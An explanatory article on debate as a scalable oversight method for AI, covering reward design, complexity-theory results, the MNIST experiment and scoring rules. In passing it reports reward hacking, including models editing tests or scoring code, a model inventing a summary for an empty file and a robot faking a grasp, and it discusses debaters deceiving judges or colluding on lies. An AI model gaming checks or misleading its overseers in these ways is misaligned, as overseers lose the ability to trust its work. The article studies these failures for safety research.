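# Debate as a scalable oversight method, and the problem of scoring arguments

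## What is debate, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check. Two AI models argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge picks a winner, and both models learn from that verdict as their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). OpenAI's announcement of the same name (2018) compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jurors could not have done the analysis themselves, but they may still be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

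### Where rewards come from

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure assigns it a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After enough repetitions, the model becomes very good at producing whatever earns a high reward, so its behavior depends heavily on how the reward is assigned.

For some tasks, a program can supply the reward. If a maths problem has a known answer, the program compares the model's final answer with the key, which is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most tasks people want a model to do have no answer key. An alternative is to learn the reward from human choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. Every so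 often, a person watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The system worked out the reward function that best explained the person's choices so far, and trained the robot on it. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip.

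This approach grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. When an AI judge replaces the person, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

The method's weak point also showed up in the 2017 work, when a robot hand that was meant to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object. It only appeared to be grasping, but the people watching approved. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see, but the fix depended on someone noticing the trick. If the supervisor cannot tell a good answer from a merely convincing one, both earn the same reward, and training will tend to find the convincing one first when it is easier to produce.

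### Specification, reward hacking and oversight

The *specification problem* is the difficulty of writing a reward that, when maximised, gives people what they want. It arises even when the goal is trivial. OpenAI wanted to offer ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality and trained its models with a reward meant to encourage one. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), that reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and use of these words then spread to responses for users who had never selected it. The people who designed the reward did not know it favoured these metaphors until they appeared in the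 models' responses.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes the more general point that a slightly wrong specification can give unacceptable results, even with a single person whose preferences are fixed and well defined. One of its examples is a chatbot trained on user approval that learns to pander to each user's opinions.

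*Reward hacking* is earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. Opportunities for it are common because most rewards are proxies. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests, which stand in for working code. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a folder of tasks, one of which was to summarise an article, but left the article's file empty. The scoring code checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring code, and made up a summary. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes less subtle hacks, in which models raised their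 scores by editing the tests or the scoring code itself.

In all of these cases, a competent person who looked closely could see what had gone wrong. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise AI systems correctly on tasks where the supervisor cannot check the work unaided. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A supervisor who does not understand the science can still score the report, but the score will be weak evidence of whether the report is right.

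Experiments can reproduce this failure on a small scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a weaker AI judge's approval as the only reward. They had the answer key but kept it out of the training. During training, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues introduce debate by considering progressively harder tasks. People can demonstrate the easiest ones, so a model can learn them by imitation. They cannot demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but they can recognise one when they see it. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to find. A second model could point out those flaws, but its criticism might be wrong, and then somebody would have to point that out, and so on. If the models continue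 until the person has heard enough to decide, the result is a debate.

The basic protocol has five steps:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The instruction to the judge could be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
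5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each model to maximise its own chance of winning.

The paper's running example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One model, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alice. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge should not stop the debate on feeling certain, since the judge could have felt certain after each of the first three moves and been wrong.

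The judge follows a single line of objection and reply through an enormous tree of possible arguments, so most of what bears on the question never comes up. In the debate over whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali, for example, nobody mentions that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasant in summer. Irving and colleagues think one line can be enough if both players are strong, because a player with a better reply would have used it. They support this with an analogy to complexity theory and a small experiment on images of digits.

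Some of the rules would look odd in a human discussion. If Alice proposes Alaska and then answers the Bali suggestion by saying "no, Hawaii", she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was enough to rebut Alaska and she has abandoned her position. A debater can also win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case and ignoring the other points, whereas a speaker in competitive debating loses credit for leaving a point unanswered. Each model picks its own answer, so the game does not require either one to defend a falsehood, but many later experiments told one debater to argue for the wrong answer.

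The model is trained by *self-play*, playing both Alice and Bob and learning from both, as game-playing programs did for Go and chess. This keeps the opponents evenly matched, whereas a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Each side also faces a harder opponent as the model improves. Since human judging time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most of the games.

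*AI Safety via Debate* expresses the hope that training will settle near an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing alone, and that at this equilibrium both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This hope rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the paper treats as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings.

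Debate grew out of work on a related scheme called *amplification*. When Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, Paul Christiano was already looking for ways to break hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. In amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, a model answers those, the person assembles a full answer, and the model trains on the result. In debate, an opponent trying to win chooses the subquestion instead. The 2018 paper describes this as an advantage when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to pick out the ones that matter. Language models at the time were too weak to test debate in words.

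### Debate in training and debate on request

Although the name doesn't make this clear, the debates in the original proposal happen during training, where they shape which answers the model gives. After training, the model can simply answer. The protocol then stops after step 2, and the person planning a holiday sees "Bali" without any argument.

Finished models can also debate whenever someone asks a question, without any further training. This is called inference-only debate, and many of the published experiments test only this. For example, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had existing models argue over programming problems and logic puzzles, then measured how well a weaker model labelled the answers as right or wrong. They also warn against confusing either kind of debate with separate work in which several models discuss a question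 and take a majority vote, with no judge or winner.

Inference-only results are relevant to training because the labels that Elasky and colleagues measured are the ones a training run would use as rewards. But they describe only the start of that run, before the debater has played thousands of games in front of the same judge and could learn which misleading arguments the judge accepts. An intermediate test is *best-of-N*, in which researchers draw N outputs from a model and keep the one the judge scores highest. This reproduces a little of training's pressure to please the judge with much less compute, but it can only select arguments the model could already produce.

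Michael complained in 2024 that the field had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, when the aim was to train models to become more accurate. Experiments that train models through debate have since appeared. Kenton and colleagues trained a model this way and report that the main benefit emerged during training, so an inference-only test would have missed it. Based on such results, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls debate a promising training protocol, but it still lists exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

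### Roles and measurements

The *judge* is the person or weaker model that reads the debate and gives the verdict. In training experiments, the judge usually stays fixed while the debaters learn. Researchers can create a gap between judge and debaters by picking a less capable model as judge, or by creating an *information asymmetry*, where the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see. In the reading-comprehension experiments Michael describes, the text is a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words.

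Many recent experiments use a one-sided form of debate. A *proposer* gives an answer and a *critic* argues against it, so the judge rules on one answer instead of choosing between two. The critic's role varies between experiments. Kenton and colleagues reward the critic when the judge rejects the proposer's answer, whether or not the answer was right. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic may agree with the proposer.

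Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits consultancy to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, and observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in much the same position. Comparing debate with consultancy should isolate what the opponent contributes. In the early studies, however, the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that this can make consultancy artificially weak, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have given. Their own consultant defends the answer it came up with. The significance of a finding that debate beats consultancy therefore depends on whether the consultant chose its answer or was assigned it.

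Experimenters also measure success in two ways. *Judge accuracy* is how often the verdict matches the true answer. *Proposal accuracy* is how often the answer a model puts forward is correct, whatever the verdict. Suppose a proposer gets 80 of 100 problems right. A judge who approves everything has a judge accuracy of 80% but has detected no errors. If a critic then persuades the judge to reject everything, judge accuracy drops to 20% while proposal accuracy stays at 80%. For this reason, both Elasky's and Kenton's groups score their judges with statistics that aren't inflated when a judge always gives the same verdict. A user of the finished model would care about proposal accuracy, since the user sees only the proposal. Judge accuracy shows whether correct answers were being rewarded during training.

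Training with an answer key rewards correct answers, whereas debate rewards a debater when the judge prefers its case, so training maximises favourable verdicts instead of the goal itself. Debate avoids the need to define a good holiday in writing, but the criterion "most useful true thing" still leaves the judge to decide what makes a good argument. Irving and colleagues admit that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous, and they considered giving both debaters an extra reward for honesty. They found that this made matters worse, because without a prior definition of honesty to reward, the two models could collude on lies that fit together.

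The verdict might measure something close to correctness, if judges side with the truth once an opponent has every reason to expose errors. It might also measure something much easier to produce, such as the length of an argument. When Kenton and colleagues first ran their game without a word limit on the critic, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem.

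## Why might a weak judge be able to decide between strong debaters?

A judge who cannot work out an answer may still be able to check one small piece of it. The answer rests on a tree of claims, and a debate follows one path through that tree. At each fork, the opponent chooses the branch, and an opponent who wants to win will choose the weakest one. The judge then has to check only the claim at the end of the path.

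Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The quality of a move depends on so many possible continuations that a novice cannot assess it by looking at the board. But a novice can watch two strong players finish the game from that position, count the score, and treat the result as evidence about the move.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Suppose a list holds 1,024 whole numbers whose true total is 51,200, and Alice tells the judge that the total is 51,207. The judge has time for a few additions and one look at the list. Bob disputes the total, and the debate goes as follows:

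1. Alice splits the list in two and states the total of each half.
2. The judge checks that her two figures add up to the total she is defending. If they don't, she loses.
3. Bob picks the half whose total he disputes.
4. Alice now has to defend that half's total, and the debate returns to step 1.

Each round halves the disputed part, from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256. After ten splits, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, and the judge looks it up.

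Alice's figures for the two halves must add up to 51,207, but the true totals add up to 51,200, so at least one of her figures is wrong. She can put the whole error of 7 in one half, divide it into 3 and 4, or overstate one half by 1,000 and understate the other by 993, but Bob can always pick a half whose figure is wrong. In symbols, suppose she claims c for a part of the list whose true total is s. If c = c₁ + c₂ and s = s₁ + s₂, then c ≠ s implies that c₁ ≠ s₁ or c₂ ≠ s₂. The same reasoning applies at every later split, and after the tenth, Alice is defending a false value for a number that the judge can see.

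If Alice had stated the correct total and the correct sum for each half, Bob would have had no wrong sum to pick, and any series of choices he made would have ended at a number that matched the list. The truthful player wins in both cases, and the judge does ten additions and checks one number against the list. A list of a million numbers would need only twenty splits.

The judge saves this effort because Bob does the work. To know which half is wrong, Bob has to add up one of them himself, and over ten rounds this takes about as much work as adding up the whole list. If he picked a half at random each round instead, and Alice had hidden the error in one number, he would reach that number in only one debate out of 1,024.

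Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting prime numbers. Alice might state how many primes are below 2²⁰⁰, and then how many are in each half of that range. After 200 splits, her claim is only about whether a single number is prime, which a computer can test quickly. The method also works for a long chain of steps, such as a simulation. Alice states the result at the end of the chain and at the halfway point, and Bob names the half that contains the mistake. Doubling the length of the chain adds only one round to the debate.

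### NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A program runs in *polynomial time*, the usual standard for efficiency, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time program can check a proof of a "yes", even if finding that proof is hard. A Sudoku puzzle may take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes one by one belongs here, since the computer only has to store its place and the count so far. PSPACE contains all of NP and is usually assumed to contain much more.

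Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, and considered which questions H could settle with different kinds of help. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge sees | The answer is "yes" when | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) = 1 | P (solvable in polynomial time) |
| An answer x from one model | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
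| A claim x from Alice and a reply y from Bob | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A debate whose length may grow polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The second row corresponds to ordinary training on a judge's approval, where the model searches for an answer and the judge has to recognise whether it is good. The last row is the paper's theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a game with alternating moves, and debate is such a game.

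Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE. The analogy leads them to hope that the models' ability, rather than the judge's weakness, will limit what debate can achieve.

That hope depends on the strong assumption that both debaters have unlimited computing power. When Alice lies about the number of primes below 2²⁰⁰, Bob must know which half of the range she has miscounted, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take him roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding the flawed sub-claim can be far harder than producing the sub-claims. Between debaters with realistic computing power, a liar might therefore win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw the opponent cannot feasibly find.

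### Why use two debaters?

A theorem from 1992 seems to make the second debater unnecessary. It shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The verifier rewrites the problem as algebra and tests the prover's claims at random points.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* why this does not help with human judgment. The algebra requires an exact mathematical definition of what is being checked, and nobody has one for whether a contract clause is clear. They therefore model human judgment as an *oracle*, a box that answers any question in one step but can't be inspected. Once a computation can consult an oracle, the single-prover theorem no longer holds in general. The PSPACE result for debate still holds, because the judge needs only the oracle's answers.

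Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, still prefer a single prover where one is enough. They argue that debate needs two equally able models, the right incentives for both, and one model that tells the truth, and they doubt these conditions will hold in practice. They prove that one prover suffices when the computation is *robust*, meaning its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. In the simplest case, if a liar must falsify at least 1% of the answers to change the result, about 300 random checks will catch the lie 95% of the time. They consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that one mistaken answer could overturn would not mean much.

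The sum of 1,024 numbers is not robust in this sense, because one false entry changes the total. A random check of one entry has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, while Bob can point the judge to it. An opponent is therefore most valuable when the answer depends on a few details, but those are also the cases where a judge's mistake about one of the details does the most damage.

### Debaters with limited computing power

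In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to remove the assumption of unlimited computing. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest debater must be able to win with about as much computation as solving the problem directly would take, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The 2018 paper expressed the hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. This definition turns that hope into a condition that a set of debate rules either meets or fails.

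Both the debaters and the judge can consult the oracle. A debater does so by predicting, from what it learned in training, how a person would answer, while the judge asks an actual person. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so the theorems keep those to a minimum.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out all T steps of a computation, including every point where it calls for human judgment. Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks that step against the earlier parts it depends on, which may mean asking a person one question. Bob can find an error by running the computation himself, so his work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows.

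This protocol uses *cross-examination*, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that cannot see what the other copies have said. Creating such a copy of a language model only requires removing the earlier messages from its input. A debater that makes up answers as the questions arrive will have trouble keeping its copies' answers consistent.

Human judgments also vary from person to person, which causes two further problems. The first arises when a process involves chance. Alice could choose a plausible outcome that suits her at every step and arrive at a result that would almost never happen. Irving and colleagues noticed this in 2018 and left it unsolved. In the 2023 protocol, Alice states the probability of each outcome, and then she and Bob each supply a random number. The two numbers together determine the outcome, so neither player can control it.

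The second problem is that small errors accumulate. If the list of 1,024 numbers contained decimals, Alice could spread her error of 7 evenly over all of them. Each number would be off by less than 0.007, and a judge who read them to the nearest tenth would not notice. She could also slightly misstate how likely people are to agree with each of a thousand judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming the computation is *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if every probability in the oracle's answers shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K × δ.

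Under this assumption, the honest side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can raise that figure as close to 100% as needed. The number of human judgments grows with K² and does not depend on T, the number of steps in the computation. Every computation satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T, but K² is then so large that running the whole computation would take less work. The protocol saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T, so the result must not be very sensitive to small shifts in opinion.

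Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice follows a written plan, which includes leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Suppose she leaves out a study and states a 75% probability that a person would find such a flaw in it. If Bob objects to that decision, the judge asks several human raters whether they see such a flaw, and nobody checks the rest of the review. Alice wins if the share who see one is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

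Doubly-efficient debate gains this efficiency by covering fewer problems than the 2018 theorem, which covers all of PSPACE, including problems whose full justification would be exponentially long. It applies only to problems where a person with enough time and patience could have verified the whole argument step by step, which excludes answers that a model reaches by reasoning it cannot write out in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that their model of debate may assume debaters are better at predicting human judgments than they are. They would keep the opponent, Bob, after training and trust Alice's output only as long as he raises no objection.

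### How much of the debate must the judge read?

A protocol might need only one human judgment and still produce a transcript that takes days to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the question and transcript together, to be sure of deciding correctly.

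Cross-examination keeps this number small, as the list of 1,024 numbers shows. Instead of revealing two subtotals at a time, Alice writes down the total and all the subtotals at the start, which makes 1,023 sums. If the total is wrong, at least one of these sums does not match its two parts, and Bob names one that doesn't. He needs only ten bits to do this, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The judge reads Bob's choice, that sum and its two parts, and does one addition instead of ten.

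The general version uses a circuit, a computation built from gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob points to one gate, and the judge reads that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

The main theorem comes from applying this trick to the judge. After an ordinary debate, Alice also writes out every step of the calculation by which the judge would have reached a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The judge now has to check only one step of its own reasoning. In this way, a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. This is written O(log n). Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, and the two results together give an exact description:

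PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

Here DQC(f) is the debate query complexity of a problem f. The "/poly" means the judge may also use a prepared reference table of polynomial size, which can depend on the question's length but not its content.

No protocol could let the judge read many fewer bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can consult at most 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on every one of the question's n bits, k must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most three bits.

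For a question of a million bits, the paper puts the minimum at about 20 queries, since log₂ of a million is about 20. The upper bound depends on the complexity of the original judge's calculation, and would be 43 queries if that calculation needed a trillion gates. Both are far smaller than a million. However, the theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and whether the result holds without that assumption is an open problem.

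Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because a short pointer can lead to a claim that takes a long time to understand. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018 with the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The judge may end up checking a single inference between statements full of unfamiliar terms. Irving and colleagues thought this might be possible, since people can sometimes follow the logic of a sentence without knowing what its words mean, but they did not know how reliably.

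### The 2018 experiment with digits

The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. For the judge, Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of its strokes. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly from 6 pixels and 48.2% from 4.

In the debates, two players saw the whole image and the judge did not. One player named the correct digit, the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen 4 or 6. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it considered more likely. A search program, rather than a trained model, played both sides. It chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, with full access to the judge. For every image, the liar tried all nine wrong digits, and the honest player had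 to beat all of them.

The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with 6 pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with 4. About half of the gain with 6 pixels, and more than two thirds of it with 4, came from making the liar name a digit in advance and stick to it. Without this commitment, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and accuracy was only 74.4% with 6 pixels and 59.7% with 4. Like Alice's written subtotals, the commitment stops a liar from changing the story to suit each new piece of evidence.

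The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let players reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player with an image of a 5 could not point to the gap where an 8 would have a stroke. Small restrictions on what debaters can show may therefore make particular lies harder to refute.

The experiment supports the basic idea that a judge that sees very little can decide better when opposing players choose what it sees. But the players could reveal only genuine pixels, so the experiment did not test how a judge handles the false statements that debaters can make. It also used no human judge and no models trained to win. Because the comparison was with random pixels, the result does not separate the benefit of having an opponent from the benefit of seeing well-chosen pixels.

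### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as the definition of what is correct. The 2023 protocol can average out random disagreement between raters, but if they all make the same mistake, it counts as the truth. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that trained debaters might steer towards the questions that people get wrong.

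They also assume that a claim can be broken into parts that together determine whether it is true. Addition works this way because the two halves of a sum determine the total. But whether a policy is wise depends on many kinds of evidence, and a single path through the debate examines only one of them. Irving and colleagues suggested that one player could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, but they were unsure this would work when the pieces combine in complicated ways. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, debate still has no good solution for correlated evidence, such as five studies that support a claim but may all rely on the same faulty data.

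Even a claim with clear parts can be too fragile to debate efficiently. Li and colleagues consider a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do but most do not, at least 17 of her 66 must not support the claim, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one by picking at random. If she says that 50 do, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob may have to check all 50 papers to find it. In their protocol, Alice loses if her argument is this fragile. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) relies on an equivalent restriction. The rule protects the judge, but it also excludes true claims that have only fragile arguments.

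Finally, a proof that honesty is a winning strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a very simple mathematical model of debate and found that even there, debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall to avoid losing. Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One then starts lying again and wins for a while.

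*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained through debate. First, the developer would have to show that training has come close to an equilibrium of the whole game, not just a point where small changes no longer help either player. Training could fall short of this equilibrium if a debater never tries certain arguments, because neither side would learn how those arguments fare.

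## What exactly is a debater rewarded for?

In training, each debater receives a numerical reward at the end of every debate. The 2018 proposal specifies only that one side's gain is the other's loss. Developers still have to decide how to turn the judge's opinion into a number, who picks the answers, who speaks last, and how to score a debate that neither side deserves to win. Each of these decisions changes what a debater can do to increase its reward.

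### Turning the judge's opinion into a number

The simplest rule gives a debater 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, however close the debate was. Irving and colleagues compare its main drawback to the way Go players who are behind start risky fights, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little.

Suppose a losing debater has two options. A sound point would leave the judge 40% convinced. A bold claim has a 20% chance of leaving the judge 90% convinced, and otherwise leaves the judge 10% convinced. Under the win-or-lose rule, the sound point earns nothing and the bold claim wins one debate in five. If the reward is the judge's confidence, the sound point earns 0.40 and the bold claim averages 0.26. The bold claim might be a lie or a subtle argument that deserves a hearing. Irving and colleagues suggest that, instead of picking a winner, the judge could award any score from −1 to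 1, with the opponent receiving its negative, although this demands more of the judge.

Another way to get a graded reward is to sample several verdicts from the judge, as Kenton and colleagues do with eight from their AI judge. The proposer receives r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r, so a six-to-two split gives the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but this does not affect either player's best strategy.

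Vote counts give a coarse score because, as Arcadia Alignment (2026) notes in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, if a judge voted five times on each solution, many solutions could tie at five out of five. The paper instead uses the probability that the judge model assigns to a win for the proposer. This score is finer, but the paper's judge has to answer in a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step), so it cannot reason in writing first. A human judge can state a probability directly. In the set-up described in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge who is 75% confident in one answer gives the debater arguing for it a small positive reward and the other debater a small negative one.

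Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used the difference between the judge's logits as the reward. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. For two possible answers, their difference is the logarithm of the odds, so the winner's reward is 1.1 when the judge is 75% convinced, 4.6 at 99%, and 6.9 at 99.9%. This rule continues to reward debaters for making a judge more certain after the judge has effectively decided. Raising the judge's confidence from 99% to 99.9% adds about twice as much reward as raising it from 50% to 75%. If the reward were the probability itself, going from 99% to 99.9% would add almost nothing.

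### Who picks the answers, and who speaks last?

Radhakrishnan's debaters, unlike those in the original proposal, could not choose their own answers. The same model argued for both answers to each reading-comprehension question, so half its arguments were for the wrong answer, and it earned a positive reward whenever one of those arguments won. This rule rewards the model for making the best case for the answer it is given, but cannot directly teach it to choose better answers.

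Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and lets experimenters measure whether the truth has an advantage. But models may be bad at arguing the side they are given. The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who could not program judged debates about code. The researchers dropped the project mainly because they could not get models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

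When both debaters choose their answers freely, they often give the same one and have little to argue about. If the judge scores each answer separately, neither debater gains by criticising the other. Requiring the judge to pick one winner gives them a reason to criticise each other, but one of them wins even when both are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako (2026), in *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight*, allowed the judge to declare two winners or two losers, but the judge used this option poorly. On coding problems that both GPT-5-mini debaters had got wrong, its verdicts were right only 11% of the time.

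In a one-sided debate, the critic can win without having a better answer, so the judge's grounds for rejecting an answer matter a great deal. Kenton and colleagues tell their judge to rule only on whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Under this instruction, a proposer with the correct answer should win even if the critic finds a real gap or error in the argument for it.

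The order of speaking can also strongly affect who wins. In the 2018 experiment with digits, when the debate used four pixels and the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won 51.0% of games moving first and 68.4% moving second. When the liar did have to name a digit, the win rates were closer, at 83.8% and 86.7%. Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as having the debaters speak simultaneously, repeating the debate with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged side a head start, like the 6.5 extra points that the second player gets in Go.

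If the proposer can reply to the critic, the designer must decide how to reward the reply. Kenton and colleagues give it the same reward as the original solution, so a reply that successfully defends a wrong answer is rewarded as much as one that successfully defends a right answer. Irving and colleagues considered using a separate agent for every turn, so that the agent making the seventh statement would have no stake in a lie told in the second. But the judge would then have to rate individual statements, which can be much harder than deciding who won.

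Some questions are too hard for either side to settle. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. The research plan behind Radhakrishnan's experiments similarly lets a debate end undecided if neither side makes a complete, convincing case. The score for a draw then affects how debaters behave. If a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, any debater with less than an even chance of winning gains by making the question look unanswerable. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might miss particular cases in which debaters did so even though an answer was available.

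### One debate under three rules

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, and 6 multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Alice proposes an answer, Bob writes one message about it, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice is right.

If Alice says 47, Bob can confirm this or quibble that "from 1 to 100" might exclude 100, which would make the answer 46. If Alice says 53, she has forgotten to subtract the 6 numbers she counted twice, and Bob can either miss this or point it out. The table shows Bob's reward under three rules, using invented vote counts.

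| Alice's answer | Bob's move | Votes for Alice | Bob earns 1 if most votes go against Alice | Bob earns the share of votes against Alice | Bob earns the share of votes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (correct) | Confirms it | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 47 (correct) | Quibbles | 6 of 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 53 (wrong) | Confirms it | 7 of 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 53 (wrong) | Points out the error | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

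When Alice is wrong, Bob does best under every rule by pointing out the error. When she is right, he does best by quibbling if his reward is the share of votes against her, and by confirming that she is right if it is the share of correct votes. Under the majority rule, he gets no reward either way in this debate, but quibbling would still be slightly rewarded over many debates. If each vote independently has a one in four chance of going to Bob, he gets at least five of the eight votes in about 3% of debates.

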